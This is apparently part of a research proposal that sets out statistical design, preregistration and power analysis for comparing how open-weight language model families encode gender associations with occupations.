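Some of these models are old because the latest releases often fall outside this size range. *Meta launches open AI model* (Davison, 2026) reports that Muse Glimmer, which Meta released as open weights in August 2026, has 30 billion parameters. AI-Radar's *A Wave of Open-Weight Innovation* describes Gemma 4 12B as a dense model, which makes it suitable for a separate panel of larger models. Qwen3.5, however, has a 9B version that could replace Qwen2.5 7B. There are also many other developers to choose from, as the newsletter Interconnects AI counts about 20 labs in China that release high-quality open models and a comparable number in the United States.

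#### Why six families

Some secondary questions have a yes-or-no answer for each family, such as whether instruction training narrows the spread of occupations. A sign test treats these answers as coin tosses. If all n families give the same answer, the two-sided p-value is

p = 2 × (1/2)ⁿ

In a two-sided sign test, agreement in four out of four families gives p = 0.125, which isn't significant, while six out of six gives 0.031. A study therefore needs at least six families, and all six must agree, because five out of six gives 0.22. To reach significance with one exception, it would need nine. Even 0.031 is somewhat too low, because families that share training text aren't independent.

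Researchers can test the main claim more sensitively by comparing how well newer and older models agree within families and across them. A permutation test then shuffles which older model is paired with which newer one. The smallest possible p-value is 0.0014 with six families, which allow 720 pairings, and 0.042 with four, which allow only 24.

#### The yardstick for chance

The ten Pythia 410M runs differ only in seed, so the agreement between them serves as the baseline for comparing model families. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) lists other models with independent seeds, including DataDecide models trained on two different text collections, C4 and Dolma. Measuring those as well would show whether agreement between seeds depends on the training text.

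This yardstick may be too lenient because it comes from a small model, Pythia 410M. The results of Fehlauer and colleagues suggest that seed noise shrinks in larger models, in which case two runs of an 8B model would agree better than two runs of Pythia 410M. Families that fall well short of the yardstick probably do differ, but those that meet it could still differ more than two 8B runs would.

New pretraining runs of a modern model would be better, but the compute required rises steeply with model size. Ai2 reports that pretraining Olmicro 275M takes about a day on one server with eight GPUs, and Olmicro 2.7B about a week on 16 such servers. Pretraining with ten seeds would take about 80 GPU-days for the smaller model and about 9,000 for the larger.

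### Items, readouts and intervention

The main list should contain 240 occupations, divided at random into a selection half and a test half. Each occupation appears in two sets of six templates, so that researchers can score two models on different templates and avoid errors the models share. Researchers should leave words such as "mother" and "father" out of the profile and use them only to check the sign of the gender direction.

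Another 40 items should be concepts with no gender stereotype. *Guilt by Association* included 21 such concepts in its tests of pronoun probabilities. When the concept was present in the scene but not connected with the person, it raised the log odds of female words by 0.11 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.23 in Mistral 7B. When the sentence connected the two, the change ranged from −0.07 in Qwen2.5 7B to +0.48 in Llama 3.2 3B. Without neutral items, researchers could mistake such a general shift for a gender association with a particular occupation. Neutral items also give a reference point for the secondary question about lean.

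Researchers then score every item with two readouts, the mean difference and a linear probe, both fitted on separate sentences with explicit gender. If the two lead to different conclusions, the result depends on the method. Researchers also apply directional ablation to the base models and measure the change in the log odds of "she" against "he", using 100 random directions as the control. Instruct models rarely start an answer with either pronoun, so researchers have to measure their output in sampled text.

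#### Choosing the layer

Researchers should use the selection half to choose one relative depth for all models. A good choice is the depth where scores from the two sets of templates agree best within each model, averaged over the panel. The choice must not depend on agreement between families, because that would bias the study towards finding the agreement it is testing for. The test half then gives the main estimate at that depth, and results at other depths serve as background.

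*Best Practice* (2026) also requires separate items for tuning and for final results. It was written by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government bodies from nine countries and the EU. The document suggests starting with 70–80% of items for tuning and 20–30% for the final evaluation, but adds that the absolute numbers matter more than the percentages. In this study, researchers use the tuning items only to choose the layer, and the final estimate needs many items, so an even split makes more sense.

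#### The proprietary arm

Researchers can give the same occupation prompts to closed models such as GPT, Claude and Gemini. Sampling five continuations of each template would give 60 per occupation. Researchers should compare these output profiles only with those of the panel's instruct models, measured in the same way, and report them as evidence about output. To guard against unannounced version changes, *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) checks the model identifier after every API call and stops if it doesn't match the registered one. This check can't detect a change the provider makes without renaming the model.

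### Preregistration and reporting

Preregistration means committing to the hypotheses and analysis before seeing the results. In its guide, the International Network describes it as best practice for AI evaluations and also recommends power analysis, confidence intervals or standard errors, and full logs. In January 2026, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, from the US standards institute NIST, introduced draft voluntary guidelines with a section on analysing and reporting results. In a companion document, NIST applies mixed-effects models to results from 22 language models and finds that this statistical method often quantifies uncertainty more precisely than current techniques. The International Network's guide explicitly excludes tests of how models tend to behave, and all three documents deal with benchmark scores rather than activations, so a gender study has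 to adapt their advice.

Open weights make preregistration harder to trust, because researchers could have run the models before registering their plans. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026), a study of similarity between models, fixed its plans before downloading new weights and used file creation times to confirm that its predictions came before the new models' scores. The file times are useful evidence, though they can't rule out an earlier test on another computer.

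The same study tested its code on artificial data with known answers, and the code passed four of six checks. One estimator was off by up to 0.057, when the tolerance was 0.02. An error that large in profile agreement would be more than half of the 0.10 margin. A gender study could use the invented models from earlier sections as checks. The code should return an agreement of 1.0 for Models A and B and −1.0 for Models C and D.

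The plan also needs rules for failed validity checks and deviations from the plan. *Natural Ungrokking* (2026) marks a prediction "unscoreable" if the measurement behind it fails a validity check, rather than counting it as a pass or a failure. A gender study could do the same for predictions about any model whose occupations spread no further than its neutral concepts. *Written Instructions Versus Searched Prompts* (2026) has a stricter rule, which made every claim in its fourth study "descriptive only" after one recorded deviation. It would be more proportionate to apply this rule only to claims that depend on the changed step, as long as the plan lists in advance which claims depend on each step.

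### How many occupations the study needs

A power simulation creates artificial data with a known answer and counts how often the study would find it. Each repetition has four steps:

- Give every occupation a value that all models share.
- Add a value for each family and another for each model, including measurement error.
- Generate ten seed runs with a chosen level of agreement.
- Run both main tests and record the results.

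To test whether the study can detect a family effect, we assume that 70% of the variance in standardised scores is shared by all models, 5% is specific to the family, and 25% comes from individual models and measurement error. Agreement is then 0.75 within families and 0.70 between them. To test whether the study can establish consistency, we assume that there is no family effect and that agreement is 0.75 both between families and between seeds. Approximating the simulation with normal distributions gives the following chances of success, rounded to the nearest five percentage points.

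| Occupations in the test half | Detects a 5% family share | Shows that agreement is within 0.10 of the seeds |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 40% | 25% |
| 60 | 85% | 60% |
| 120 | 95% | 85% |

Establishing consistency takes more occupations than detecting a difference. The family test compares agreements over the same occupations, so much of the error from the choice of occupations cancels out. Less of it cancels out in the comparison with Pythia, and the approximation conservatively treats Pythia's errors as independent of the panel's.

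The chance of establishing consistency also depends on how well seeds agree. If agreement is only about 0.60, as in Tang and Jiang's BERT runs, that chance is 65% with 120 test occupations and 90% with 240. Researchers should measure seed agreement in the Pythia runs first, then fix the number of occupations before scoring the panel. Tang and Jiang's list of 923 professions would be long enough for either number.

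#### Computing cost

Measuring activations takes little compute. Suppose researchers fit the gender direction on 18,000 sentences of about 30 tokens each, score all 280 items in twelve templates, and repeat the test prompts with each of the 100 random directions removed. That comes to about 2.3 million tokens per model. At two operations per weight for each token, an 8B model needs about 4 × 10¹⁶ operations, which take roughly 12 minutes on a GPU that sustains 50 trillion operations per second.

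All 24 base and instruct models would take about five hours, plus time to load them and generate text. Yahia and colleagues used GPUs with 48 gigabytes of memory, enough to hold any model in the panel even in 32-bit precision.

### Does a standard protocol favour some families?

The main objection to this design is that using the same templates and layer rule for every model may not be fair to all of them. If researchers developed both on Llama, the measurements might work better for Llama, and a weaker signal in Gemma could come from the protocol. The International Network acknowledges this problem for capability tests, where a prompt that suits one model may lead testers to underestimate another. The language of the templates can also favor some models. *Multilingual GSM-Symbolic* (2026) puts the share of English in pretraining data at about 90% for OLMo 2 and Olmo 3 but only 40% for Apertus,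 so English templates may suit Olmo better.

Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026) provide evidence in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* that procedures tuned on one model often don't transfer to another. They tested 11 combinations of prompts and settings on 20 models, in two tasks where the correct result was no effect. In 73.9% of cases for one task and 72.7% for the other, a combination that produced a false effect in one model did not do so in the next model released. In a preregistered test on a new model, six of seven false effects disappeared. These were text classification tasks, so the percentages can't be applied to gender directions, but they are a good reason not to develop a protocol on the models it will compare.

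Researchers can reduce the problem by developing the whole protocol on models outside the panel, such as Pythia. They can also run a second analysis, choosing the best layer separately for each model with the same rule and selection items. If families agree only when layers are chosen this way, the standard protocol probably missed a similarity. If they disagree in both analyses, poor layer matching is a less likely explanation.

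Thomas and colleagues' remedy is to register the analysis, then run it on the first eligible model released afterwards. For this study, that could be the next dense base model with 7 to 9 billion weights from a developer outside the panel. The researchers would predict its average agreement with the twelve existing models. Nobody could have tuned the protocol on this new model, although one model can't establish a general rule.

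### Controlled models or widely used ones

Small research models such as Pythia, DataDecide and Olmicro offer much better control than the panel. But few people use them, and their associations may differ from those of an 8B model trained on a hundred times as much text. The panel's models are more widely used, but a gap between Llama and Qwen has no obvious cause.

Using both kinds of model is worth the modest extra effort. The panel shows whether released families differ, and the research models can help explain why. If the 25 DataDecide models agreed almost as well as runs that differ only in seed, data recipes would be a less likely explanation for a gap between Llama and Qwen, but if they agreed much less well, data would be a leading candidate. If the budget covers only one kind, the panel should come first, because only it compares the families in question.

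### From results to conclusions

Researchers should register the following table with the rest of the plan. "Shortfall" means agreement between seeds minus agreement between families. The shortfall counts as within the margin if the upper limit of its one-sided 95% interval is below 0.10, and beyond the margin if the lower limit is above 0.10.

| Pattern | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| Occupations in a model spread no further than neutral concepts or along random directions | The study found no clear gender signal in that model, and its order is unscoreable |
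| The two readouts lead to different verdicts | The answer depends on the method, so the study supports no general claim about order |
| The shortfall is neither clearly within nor clearly beyond the margin | Inconclusive; the study needs more occupations or more runs |
| The shortfall is within the margin | Families agree on order about as well as the seed runs do |
| The shortfall is within the margin, but models agree better within families than between them | Families differ in order, but by too little to matter under the registered standard |
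| The shortfall is beyond the margin, and models agree better within families than between them | Families order occupations differently |
| The shortfall is beyond the margin, but agreement is just as low within families | Models differ, but the study gives no evidence that family is the reason |
| Order agrees, but both models of one family have a much wider spread | Families share an order but differ in strength |
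| Order agrees, but ablation changes the output much more in some families | Families encode similar associations but rely on them to different degrees |
| Base models agree on order, but instruct models don't | Later training probably introduced the difference |
| Proprietary and open-weight models have similar output profiles | Their outputs are consistent; their activations may or may not be |
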